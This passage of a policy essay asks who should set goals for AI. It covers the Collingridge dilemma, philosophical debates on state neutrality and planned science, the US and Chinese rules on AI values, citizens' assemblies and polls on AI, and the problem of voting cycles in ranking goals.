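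Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission decided that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commission could see the dust, but nobody could have predicted the suburbs, the traffic jams or the effect on the climate with enough confidence to act. Jung uses the car to argue that societies should set a direction for AI early, but Collingridge's version shows how that might go wrong. A government that had set a mission for the car in 1908 would probably have tarred the roads, which would have made driving more attractive.

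Collingridge concluded that because people can't foresee a technology's effects, they should prefer choices that are easy to reverse and that keep alternatives available. This advice counts equally against making large early commitments and against letting one company's product become indispensable while the government waits for more evidence.

### How the objections apply to AI

A government that tries to choose the technology faces a worse knowledge problem with AI than with trains or aircraft. A specification that takes officials a year to write may describe a tool that nobody wants by the time they publish it. They may also subsidise a tool for a task that the next general model could do for a few pounds. The problem is much smaller if they commit only to a result. For example, a contract that pays developers to reduce the share of children who leave primary school obese, whatever model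 they use, doesn't become obsolete when a better model comes out.

Capture is a bigger danger with AI, at least for goals that depend on the most advanced models. Only a few companies build these models, and they employ many of the people who understand them. If a government asked those companies which problems to put on its list, as Britain asked potential bidders for the Challenge Fund, they would probably suggest problems that need a lot of computing power. Capture is less likely where many small developers can rent a model and compete for a contract.

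Failing AI software should be easier to abandon than Concorde was. A school can stop using a menu planner at the end of term, and no town depends on making it for jobs. Public supercomputers and publicly owned models are harder to abandon, as Concorde was, because they need buildings, permanent staff and years of spending, and politicians take pride in them.

The Collingridge dilemma is especially acute for AI because it spreads so quickly. Companion apps won tens of millions of users before anyone could have studied the effects of ten years' use. Waiting is therefore risky, but that doesn't settle what a government should restrict. The dilemma matters less for funding, since a government that pays for a trial of school menus can end the trial if the menus turn out badly. Some inexpensive precautions also follow from Collingridge's advice, such as short contracts, records that stay in public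 hands and staff who can still do the work without the software.

Even if a government avoids these mistakes, AI doesn't turn a social problem into a technical one. A mission to find a drug with AI is somewhat like Apollo until patients have to take the drug and health services have to pay for it. A mission against childhood obesity is more like the effort to end homelessness, which made the clearest progress with a group that one department already knew and could offer homes. The equivalent for obesity might be a few hundred schools where officials already weigh the children, with one department in charge of a budget for better food as well as software.

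## Who has the right to choose the goals?

Even if a government ran a programme like this well, people could still object to its goals. Some taxpayers would rather spend the money on clean rivers, and some think that what families eat is none of the state's business. Political philosophers debated such objections long before anyone proposed goals for AI.

### Is health a neutral goal?

Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin held that a state should be neutral about what makes a life good. A neutral state would protect both a monk and a banker, for example, without backing the ideals of either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) sets out several versions of this principle. Under one, a state may promote a good only if the people it governs consent. Under another, a consensus in society is enough. A third bars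 officials from defending a policy by appealing to ideals that reasonable people dispute.

The consent version, read literally, would stop an obesity programme and most other public spending, because somebody always objects. The other two versions would allow the programme, because nearly everyone wants children to be healthy. Rawls counted health among the "primary goods", which are useful to people whatever else they want from life.

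Neutrality is a bigger obstacle to a policy on AI companions. A health service stays neutral if it refuses to fund them for lonely widowers because users fall ill more often, but not if it refuses because it considers human friendship more valuable than the artificial kind. Some philosophers would also reject a policy that promoted one ideal of friendship over another to improve health, just as they would reject a state religion meant to keep the peace.

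Perfectionists reject neutrality. They think some activities and relationships are good whether or not people want them, and that a state may help people enjoy them. The best-known modern version comes from Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, presents as a liberal case against the neutral state. Raz valued autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, and thought it required enough worthwhile options. A widower can't choose to join a chess club if every one in town has closed. On this view, a government that pays for a club adds to his freedom. Perfectionists can also accept that many lives are equally good and ask the state to be neutral among those.

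Moderate perfectionists often prefer subsidies to bans, but subsidies have critics too. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron thought that changing what people's options cost in order to improve their choices could be manipulative, and insulting to adults who can judge for themselves. George Sher replied that every government affects what people want and what things cost, so doing it on purpose takes away no further freedom. Mazzucato similarly claims that governments shape markets whether they mean to or not. Dworkin accepted that other people always influence how we live, but he wanted that influence to come from millions of separate decisions, not from a majority imposing its own. Subsidies also involve coercion, because people have to pay the taxes that fund them. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that moderate perfectionism relies on indirect coercion but considers that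 coercion morally justifiable.

A government that only pays for obesity tools doesn't need to win this argument. Jung proposes slowing companion apps even when they pass every safety test. That is harder to defend without perfectionism, unless the delay is only meant to find out whether the apps do harm.

Neutrality doesn't determine which acceptable goal should come first, though. Reducing childhood obesity, childhood cancer and homelessness among veterans would all pass the test, but no budget covers everything, so somebody has to rank them. British scientists argued over a similar task in the 1930s and 1940s.

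### Planned science and free science

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Communist, argued for planning science in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He thought British science was short of money, badly organised and already steered by industry and the military, which paid for much of it. He wanted to direct it toward needs such as food, housing and health, under flexible plans that scientists would help draw up.

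Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had left Nazi Germany for Manchester, became one of Bernal's main opponents. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces fit together. If one person directs everybody, the team can do no better than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can see what to try next. Scientists do this by reading each other's published results, and none of them has to know what the finished picture will look like.

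Polanyi also argued that nobody can aim basic research at a practical result: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was 40 years old and the first atomic bomb explosion was only a few months away.

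Polanyi's other main evidence is an episode from the same year, when the committee that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped to write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities took little notice. One of its committees had called for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody told Polanyi, who was a professor of chemistry at Manchester. The episode shows that some eminent scientists wrote a weak list, but that is little evidence that nobody could write a good one.

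The atomic bomb is also evidence against Polanyi's argument. No official could have planned relativity, but once physicists had discovered nuclear fission, the American government set out to build a bomb and succeeded within a few years. Polanyi allowed for emergencies in which scientists willingly work on public tasks, and he explicitly excluded research in industrial and government laboratories. His argument therefore defends the independence of basic science. It has little bearing on software for school menus, but is more relevant to the scientific challenges in the Genesis Mission.

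Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone depends on their seeing each other's work, like people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so his case doesn't easily apply to them. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need moderating.

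Polanyi would let scientists decide where research money goes, moving it from exhausted fields to ones where discoveries are coming quickly. They would judge a project by its plausibility, originality and scientific value, which includes how interesting the subject is. These criteria don't include usefulness, so scientists would have no special reason to study a disease that kills millions of poor people unless the research was also good science.

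### What would informed citizens choose?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher wanted scientists' knowledge to count without giving them the last word on what matters. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he called science "well-ordered" if its research agenda matches the one that an ideal group of citizens would choose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* describes how the group would work:

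1. People with different wishes learn what research might achieve, listen to each other and revise what they want.
2. Impartial experts estimate the chances of getting it.
3. A disinterested arbitrator draws up possible agendas.
4. The group votes for the one that best reflects the community's wishes.

Kitcher thought this meeting would be impossible to hold, because the group would have to represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born. He instead wanted institutions that would reach roughly the same answers by other means. He contrasted this with "vulgar democracy", in which people choose research based on what they want before they know what is possible or how it would affect others.

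Kitcher thought the group would divide medical research money among diseases in proportion to the suffering each causes. *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher, 2009) proposes this as the "fair-share principle". Actual spending was far from proportional. Health campaigners spoke of a "10/90 gap", meaning that only about 10 percent of spending on health research went to the problems behind 90 percent of the world's disease.

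Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, replies that nobody can know what the ideal citizens would choose, even in medicine. In an invented example of the difficulty, a government has £90 million for research on two diseases, X and Y. X causes twice as much suffering as Y, but each pound spent on Y is three times as likely to produce a treatment.

| Principle | Disease X | Disease Y |
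|---|---|---|
| Fair share: money follows suffering | £60 million | £30 million |
| Efficiency: each pound goes where it relieves the most suffering | Nothing | £90 million |
| Equal effort for each disease | £45 million | £45 million |
| Equal chance of a treatment for each disease | £67.5 million | £22.5 million |

Thoughtful people could defend any of these. They might also give priority to whichever disease affects people who are already badly off. Choosing between health, education and astronomy is harder still, because there is no common unit such as suffering from disease. Larroulet Philippi doubts that a real panel of citizens could reveal the ideal answer, since no actual group understands all of science or cares about everyone else's wishes as much as Kitcher requires.

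Other critics doubt that the ideal is worth aiming at. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, finds that neither Kitcher's reasons for it nor traditional arguments for democracy support it. Brown, in a review of Kitcher's *Science in a Democratic Society*, observes that Kitcher seems content to let an elite rule if it gets close to the right answers. John Dewey, from whom Kitcher takes much of his account of democracy, would have preferred real participation even if it led to quite different answers.

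This matters for a programme such as Genesis, which officials drew up without public involvement. The energy secretary could claim that well-informed citizens would have chosen the same 33 challenges, and nobody could prove otherwise. The fair-share principle is more useful as a check on officials than as a formula. If a government spends very little on a disease that causes great suffering, it should at least have to explain why. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what a perfect society looks like.

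### If the state abstains

Supporters of goal-setting say that someone is already choosing the goals. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, points out that AI companies decide which risks are acceptable and when to release a system. Sara Riso, who works for Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, believes that societies can't rely on companies or markets alone to steer AI toward shared goals. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, criticises the common excuse that these decisions should be left to big technology companies because only they have the skill and speed to win an AI race against undemocratic rivals.

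Riso's examples are mostly about safety and access. OpenAI paused work on a model that had shown advanced hacking abilities, and an American government order restricted access to some of Anthropic's models, which showed Europeans how easily they could lose it. These are good examples of power that European voters never granted, but they are weaker evidence about who decides what AI is used for, because customers have a say in that too.

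If companies now choose which problems AI addresses, a government that stays out leaves the choice to them. That doesn't by itself give the government a better right to choose. A customer who dislikes one company's product can often buy another, while a taxpayer can't opt out of funding a government mission. But voters can remove a government, and the residents of a care home may have had no say in whether it bought AI companions.

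Companies sometimes claim to be democratising AI, by which they mean letting more people use it. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, object that this use of the word ignores collective governance. They recall a 1950s toy laboratory that let families handle real uranium but gave them no say in nuclear policy.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes giving the public a larger direct role in AI governance. He argues that broad participation isn't needed to make governance legitimate and overlaps with existing institutions. It also uses a lot of resources, which can create new injustices. For instance, a parent with two jobs has less time for public hearings than a retired lawyer. Himmelreich adds that the public can overlook moral problems, and that participation is the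 wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out policy more democratic.

A supporter of goal-setting can accept all of this. If existing institutions are good enough, an elected government may set goals for AI as it does for roads and schools. But under some existing institutions, voters have only very indirect influence over the decision, as they did with the Genesis challenges.

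*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that participation matters even when it doesn't improve the decision. It cites an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may have valued being heard, or that the discussion may have convinced them the division was already the best available. They also draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people should help decide the conditions under which they act.

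Both arguments are strongest for people directly affected by a particular system. A family that could lose its benefits because of an algorithm has a strong claim to a hearing, but it is less clear that everyone needs a personal say in whether a laboratory studies batteries or fusion. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* favours indirect democratic oversight because of the cost and burden of wide participation, a reason similar to Himmelreich's. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that doing so may have drawbacks.

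A majority could impose its opinions whether the public takes part through elections, polls or assemblies. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley worries that people who talk about democracy sometimes mean that everyone should share the same values, and dismiss anyone who disagrees.

### Goals for what people think

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on which AI models the American government may buy. It requires language models to be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and to be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

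Some of the complaints behind the order are about accuracy. One image generator had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a government can reasonably want a model that gets history right. But American conservatives oppose every ideology the order names. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. Social scientists study and argue about both, so a government that treats them as distortions is taking a side while demanding neutrality from everyone else.

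Trump was blunter at the signing, where he said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). President Biden's order on AI had warned that careless use could worsen inequality and discrimination. Brookings, an American think tank, points out that Trump treated that concern as the ideology to remove. Nighohossian had worried that a state-built model would change its values with each administration, and the purchasing rules have now done much the same to private models.

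China's rules reach much further. The main ones, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023.

| | American order | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| Values required | Truthfulness and "ideological neutrality" | "Core socialist values" |
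| What the government objects to | Hidden partisan judgments, with DEI as the main example | Content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the country's image, among other things |
| Main check | Contract terms, with disclosure of a model's instructions or test results | A security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion |
| Penalty | Loss of the contract, plus the cost of removing the model | Orders to correct the service, suspension and other legal penalties |

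In 2024, a Chinese standards committee added detailed tests. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 percent of another set about subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore couldn't comply by making its model refuse all questions about politics, because the model had to give acceptable answers.

An American who dislikes the government's preferred model can use another one, and Trump's order states that the government should hesitate to regulate private models. A person in China has no such choice among legal public services. The order could still affect private users, because a company that finds it expensive to maintain a separate version for the government may change the model for everyone. Vague terms such as "ideological dogmas" add to the pressure on companies, since a cautious company will avoid anything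 an official might describe that way.

### Keeping problems apart from opinions

One way to tell the two kinds of power apart is by how officials would measure success. They can judge a programme against childhood obesity by weighing children. Jung's mission for a "fact-checked and trusted online information ecosystem" is more dangerous, because someone would have to decide which claims pass the check and officials would have to measure what people trust. A government could pursue a safer version by paying for public archives and local reporters without choosing what they publish.

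Even a health goal can involve opinions. If a health service pays for a chatbot that gives families advice on food, officials will probably want it to follow the official guidelines, which can be wrong. For decades, American dietary guidelines included a specific limit on cholesterol in food, which the 2015–2020 edition dropped. A government may give advice in its own name, as it does on smoking. It becomes a problem when the government hides its advice inside a product that people think is independent, or stops other products from giving different advice. Paying a developer based on whether children become healthier, whatever its software recommends, avoids some of this problem.

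Legal rights can help to limit the government's control over AI's goals. In 1991, the US Supreme Court let the government stop doctors in a family-planning programme it funded from counselling patients about abortion. In 2013, the court ruled that the government could not require groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. Roughly, the government may decide what its own programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an agency could specify how its own chatbot answers but couldn't make the developer change the version everyone else uses. To rely on this argument, a developer would first have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as protected speech.

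Rights also need someone to enforce them. Trump's order expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a citizen who thought an agency had bought a slanted model would need another law to challenge the purchase. China's constitution promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it.

A sunset clause makes a power expire unless the legislature renews it. This would suit rules about models' values, because opponents would get a regular chance to show what the rules had done. It suits health funding less well, since a programme for children may need ten years of steady money. A legislature could guarantee that money for a decade and still put a two-year limit on any power over models' outputs. But a majority that wants to control those outputs can keep renewing the power.

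Rival funders protect people whom the majority dislikes. Polanyi mentions that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for 25 years. Its leaders had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Because the state controlled the laboratories, journals and jobs, geneticists who disagreed had nowhere else to go. Bernal, who had wanted planning to serve human needs, publicly defended Lysenko. Polanyi thought the number of funders did not matter as long as scientific opinion guided the money. But scientists with only one funder have little protection if politicians stop listening to them.

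Charities, universities and regional governments could fund AI work on problems that a national list leaves out, and people could switch to models that officials did not help shape. Such funding is realistic for inexpensive projects such as school menus, but few other funders could match the billions behind the Genesis Mission. And if the few companies that build the most capable models all want contracts from the same government, switching between their models may not give people very different views.

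## How could the public take part in choosing the goals?

Jung suggests several ways for the public to help choose a government's goals for AI, including elections, citizens' assemblies, polls, and trial releases of products that people can then criticise. Someone also has to rank the goals and find money for the first one, which is harder than collecting opinions. Experiments with public participation in AI have rarely got that far.

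### Elections and parliaments

A national goal needs a budget vote in parliament, even if an assembly or a poll first suggested it, because parliament controls public money. For example, if a party puts Jung's target for childhood obesity in its manifesto and wins, the finance ministry sets aside money for it in the budget, and parliament votes on that budget.

Jung would like legislatures to spend more time defining missions and sub-targets, but lists the public's limited time for such detail as a drawback. Hardly anyone will choose a party for its view on the baseline year of an obesity target, and voters barely noticed the milestones that Starmer's government set for its missions. Voters also choose between whole programmes, so someone who backs a party for its tax policy also votes for its AI goals, whether or not they have read them.

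It is even harder for the public to help choose the goals of military AI, because governments keep much of it secret. Jung would settle for published limits on how armed forces use AI, and accepts that some people would see even these limits as a disadvantage against rival countries.

### Did the 2026 midterms give a mandate?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but very few voters seem to have had AI in mind. When Echelon Insights (2026), a polling firm, asked in June for the country's biggest issue, 1 percent named AI. Four percent put it first or second, compared with 46 percent for the cost of living. In July, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy. The economy was still their main concern on election day, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). Brent Buchanan, a Republican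 pollster quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

Chow (2026) reads the election differently in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, arguing that anger about data centres helped shape key races and that pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Both accounts can be true. If 1 percent of voters in a district switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between them changes by two points, enough to decide a close race.

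Voters were clearer about what they didn't want. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building one in their own community. Buchanan's respondents put AI companies and data centres among the industries Democrats should crack down on, along with health insurers and drug companies. In another poll, described in Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81 percent of voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for AI regulation and job protection.

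None of this is a mandate about what AI should be for. People voting on a data centre could limit the building, but they couldn't ask for its computers to be used for childhood cancer research. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told Newsweek's panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing happening with AI.

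The new Congress can fairly claim public support for regulating AI companies, but it would still have to make the case for directing AI toward housing or health. Harbath also found voters sceptical of large federal AI contracts, which is a problem for anyone hoping to steer AI through government purchasing.

### Citizens' assemblies

Most people have little time to study the options, so a citizens' assembly has a small group study them in depth. Organisers choose the members by lot, experts give evidence, and the members deliberate and make recommendations. A government could give the members a list of options with costs, ask them to rank the options, and fund their top choice in its next budget.

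The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers, most of them from universities in Lausanne and Geneva, wrote to 7,000 people picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers then drew 40 members, adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

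This corrected some of the bias among volunteers. Graduates made up 49 percent of volunteers but 38 percent of members. People clearly on the political right made up 11 percent of those who answered the questionnaire, 7 percent of volunteers and 8 percent of members. The organisers could do little about the nine in ten people who never replied.

Over four days the members questioned experts and politicians, sorted their concerns into eight issues, cut these to five and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, steady research funding, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Most of the proposals are about governing AI. One of the few with a wider social goal was to spend more on sports clubs, theatre and scouts so that people keep meeting in person, which might help lonely people more than any app. The proposals don't include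 sums or dates, and the organisers offered them only for politicians and institutions to consider.

Belgium ran a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. According to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024), the government drew 60 people from 16,000 invitations, and they met for three weekends. One of their three questions, about what politicians and companies in Europe should focus on over the next five years, came close to goal-setting. But the organisers wanted broad "visions" and avoided specific recommendations. The first of the panel's nine messages, as summarised in *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024), was that AI should help people at work without replacing them.

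It is hard to find any effect of the panel on policy. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met, and Press Club Brussels Europe noted that EU policy didn't sufficiently cover the members' worries about deepfakes and the environment. Petit and Oleart, who observed the sessions, write in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) that they doubt the organisers ever meant the results to serve a concrete policy aim. They call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to legitimise a policy that was already settled.

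The evidence of the organisers' influence is mostly about which experts spoke. More than 40 took part, largely from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. After panel members criticised AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the mix of experts for the last one. This is good evidence that they influenced the discussion, but weaker evidence that they changed the outcome, because the 60 ordinary Belgians on the panel might have wanted more investment in AI anyway. A government could test whether the choice of experts affects the outcome by running two panels with different experts.

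In late 2024, a jury of 24 people in Ireland considered AI in health care. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that they recommended strong legislation and regulation. An Irish parliamentary committee has also called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* lists this among the 85 recommendations in the committee's first report, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the committee repeated the call in June 2026. If politicians have to ask twice for an assembly, its members may struggle to get their conclusions adopted.

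### Polls and online deliberation

Polls are cheaper and reach far more people. A government could ask a representative sample to divide £100 million among several goals, average the answers and fund the goals in proportion. Most polls on AI, however, let people ask for things without giving anything up. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, considers polling useful only as a broad indicator of how the public judges different proposals.

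Survey answers can also depend heavily on the question. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries for *Built on Shared Knowledge*. When it asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. When it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67 percent chose cash sent directly to people and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services.

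A minister could quote either result. The organisation suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them, and 56 percent of respondents distrusted their own government. The two questions also differ, since a person might reasonably want a hospital from the local authority but cash from a distant global fund.

The survey also covered what would make AI beneficial for people's communities. Creating and protecting jobs, accessible health care and better education tied at 21 percent each, so the results don't give a government a single first priority. Two thirds of the respondents were under 35 and all of them had internet access, so they don't represent the world's population well.

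For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI system interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 70 languages. Anthropic then used Claude to sort each person's main hope into one category. The most common, at 19 percent, was doing better at work. Only 9.4 percent mainly wanted AI to solve problems of society such as disease, poverty or climate change. But the interviewer had asked what AI would do "for you" if you could wave a magic wand, which favored personal answers, so people who mentioned their own jobs may care just as much about public goals. The sample was also limited to users of one company's AI who chose to take part.

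Online deliberation lets people respond to each other's ideas. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, the civic platform Make.org and four partners invited anyone to suggest how AI could serve the public good. According to *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes on 649 proposals. On average, each participant voted on about ten proposals, fewer than 2 percent of the total. The organisers could identify popular ideas, but hardly anyone had compared all the proposals.

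Another online tool, Polis, groups participants who vote alike, so that organisers can look for statements with support in every group. Civic AI's *Polis Deliberation Mirror* (2026) describes a small trial in which 62 people voted on 20 statements about which uses of AI they would accept. The leading statement, that schools should teach children to question what AI tells them, had 94 percent support overall and 88 percent in the least supportive group. This method works well for finding agreement but poorly for setting priorities, because participants can agree with all 20 statements without choosing between them.

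### Release followed by public review

People often find it easier to judge a product they can see. A developer could release one to a limited number of users, publish the results, and change or withdraw it after a public discussion. The government would expand funding for the uses that reviewers valued most. Jung likes that this lets innovation continue, but warns that the products may do harm in the meantime and that reversing course may be difficult. Reviewers would also need much better information. Jung complains that official surveys cover which AI technologies businesses use but not what they use them for.

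Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had 144 members of the public review a government AI tool that analyses responses to consultations. They learned about AI in general and then about the tool, discussed the risks and benefits, and voted on whether the government should use it and under what conditions. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the developers accepted every recommendation, including those to test alternatives to OpenAI's model and to measure the tool's environmental impact.

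In Cambridgeshire, almost 100 residents drew up principles for AI in local government and later examined six research projects on problems such as housing, social care and fly-tipping. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) reports that the residents cared more about whether a project met a real need than how sophisticated it was. They also didn't want AI to make up for failing public systems. Their comments informed the projects as they developed.

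Participants' attitudes can change during such sessions. Nesta's participants became more comfortable with AI in public services, and members of the Swiss assembly came to see AI more favourably. They may have changed their minds simply because they learned more about AI. But the main speaker in Switzerland came from the AI centre that organised the assembly, so a sceptic could reasonably want results from a group with a different speaker. The members did, however, rate the organisers as highly neutral.

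Reviewers can only improve or reject products that already exist. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find neglected problems. If no company has made a tool to reduce childhood obesity, for example, the subject may never come up.

### Rules for AI, or uses for AI?

Many public exercises have dealt with how AI should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the result. Fast Forward's *Sigmund Droid* calls these principles one of the first collectively designed constitutions for an AI model. That year, OpenAI began its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide what rules AI should follow. People can help write such rules without having a say in whether companies use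 a chatbot for medicine or marketing.

In a newer proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang call for a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. This would also leave open what that AI should be used for.

| Trial | What the organisers asked about | What happened to the answers |
|---|---|---|
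| Collective constitution, 2023 | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a model on them |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | AI's development, risks and opportunities in Europe | Politicians and companies received nine messages |
| Irish jury, 2024 | AI in health care | The jury published recommendations |
| Paris summit consultation, 2024 | Ideas for AI that serves the public good | The organisers published the most popular ideas |
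| Cambridge and Liverpool dialogue, 2024 | What AI could do for four government missions | They informed a university's policy work |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | AI in general | The members published 20 proposals |
| Cambridgeshire dialogue, 2025–26 | Principles for local government, then six projects | They informed the projects and an ethical framework |
| Nesta's sessions | Whether and how to use one government tool | The developers accepted every recommendation |
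| Collective Intelligence Project's survey | Sharing the wealth from AI, and where AI could help | The organisation published the results |

The clearest effects came when one developer controlled the product under discussion and was willing to listen. Only the Cambridgeshire dialogue and the one in Cambridge and Liverpool were mainly about which problems AI should work on. They involved about 140 people in total, and in both, someone other than the participants had already chosen most of the problems.

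The Cambridge and Liverpool dialogue came closest to goal-setting. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes how recruiters found 40 people who broadly reflected the British population and paid them £180 each for a day's workshop. They discussed what AI could do for four of the Labour government's missions: health, crime, education and clean energy. Participants received a list of current problems for each mission, taken from Labour's manifesto and think-tank papers, and could add to it. They then picked one or two to discuss with AI specialists.

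Many participants wanted AI to take over paperwork so that nurses, teachers and police officers would have more time for people. They also thought it could help prevent illness in early childhood. On energy, some feared that AI would become a "quick fix" that distracted from existing solutions.

Each participant discussed two of the four missions, one in the morning and one in the afternoon, and nobody had to say whether health should come before energy. The participants gave officials a useful description of what a good AI service would look like, but they gave no advice on how to divide a budget.

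### When majorities go in a circle

Jung lists the difficulty of ranking conflicting goals as the main drawback of assemblies and polls. Sometimes a group can't produce a ranking even if every member has a clear one. An assembly of 90 people choosing one goal for a £90 million AI programme could face this problem.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 parents | Health | Climate | Housing |
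| 30 farmers | Climate | Housing | Health |
| 30 renters | Housing | Health | Climate |

In a vote between health and climate, health wins by 60 to 30 with the votes of parents and renters. Climate beats housing by the same margin, with the votes of parents and farmers. But housing also beats health by 60 to 30, because farmers and renters prefer it. So whichever goal the assembly picks, two thirds of its members would prefer one particular alternative.

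Points don't help here. If each member gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, every goal gets 90 points.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a voting method must work for any set of individual rankings of three or more options, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and order any two options using only how people rank those two. Arrow showed that such a method can always give a consistent ranking only if a single person's ranking decides everything.

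If the members of a large assembly ranked three goals at random, majority preferences would form a circle about 9 percent of the time, for example by favoring A over B, B over C, and C over A. Circles may be less common in practice, because real opinions aren't random and members who talk to each other may come to see the options in a similar way. But the risk generally rises with the number of options, and the Genesis Mission has 33 challenges.

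An agenda rule would settle the matter by having the assembly vote on two goals and then on the winner against the third. Health beats climate, climate beats housing, and housing beats health, so the goal that joins last always wins. If the assembly starts with health against climate, for example, health wins and then loses to housing. The person who sets the order can therefore choose the result without casting a vote.

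Members also have a reason to vote against their real preferences. If the first vote is between health and climate, the parents can see that health would go on to lose to housing, their last choice. If they vote for climate instead, it wins the first round and then beats housing, so they get their second choice. Drawing the order of the votes by lot would take power away from the chair, but the national priority would then depend on chance.

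The assembly could also split the £90 million budget equally, giving each of the three goals £30 million. Every group would get something, and the members would not need to agree on a ranking. But if each programme needs at least £40 million to work, all three would fail, when the same money could have funded two successful ones. To fund only two, the members would have to decide which goal to drop, and each group would drop a different one.

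Splitting the money therefore suits goals that can start small, such as trials of school menus. For goals that need a laboratory or a supercomputer, a vote in random order is probably better than spreading the money too thinly. In either case, the organisers should fix the rule before anyone knows how the members rank the goals, and publish the result of every pairing. Parliament could then see whether the winner had beaten all the other goals or had come first by luck.

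### Making a public choice binding

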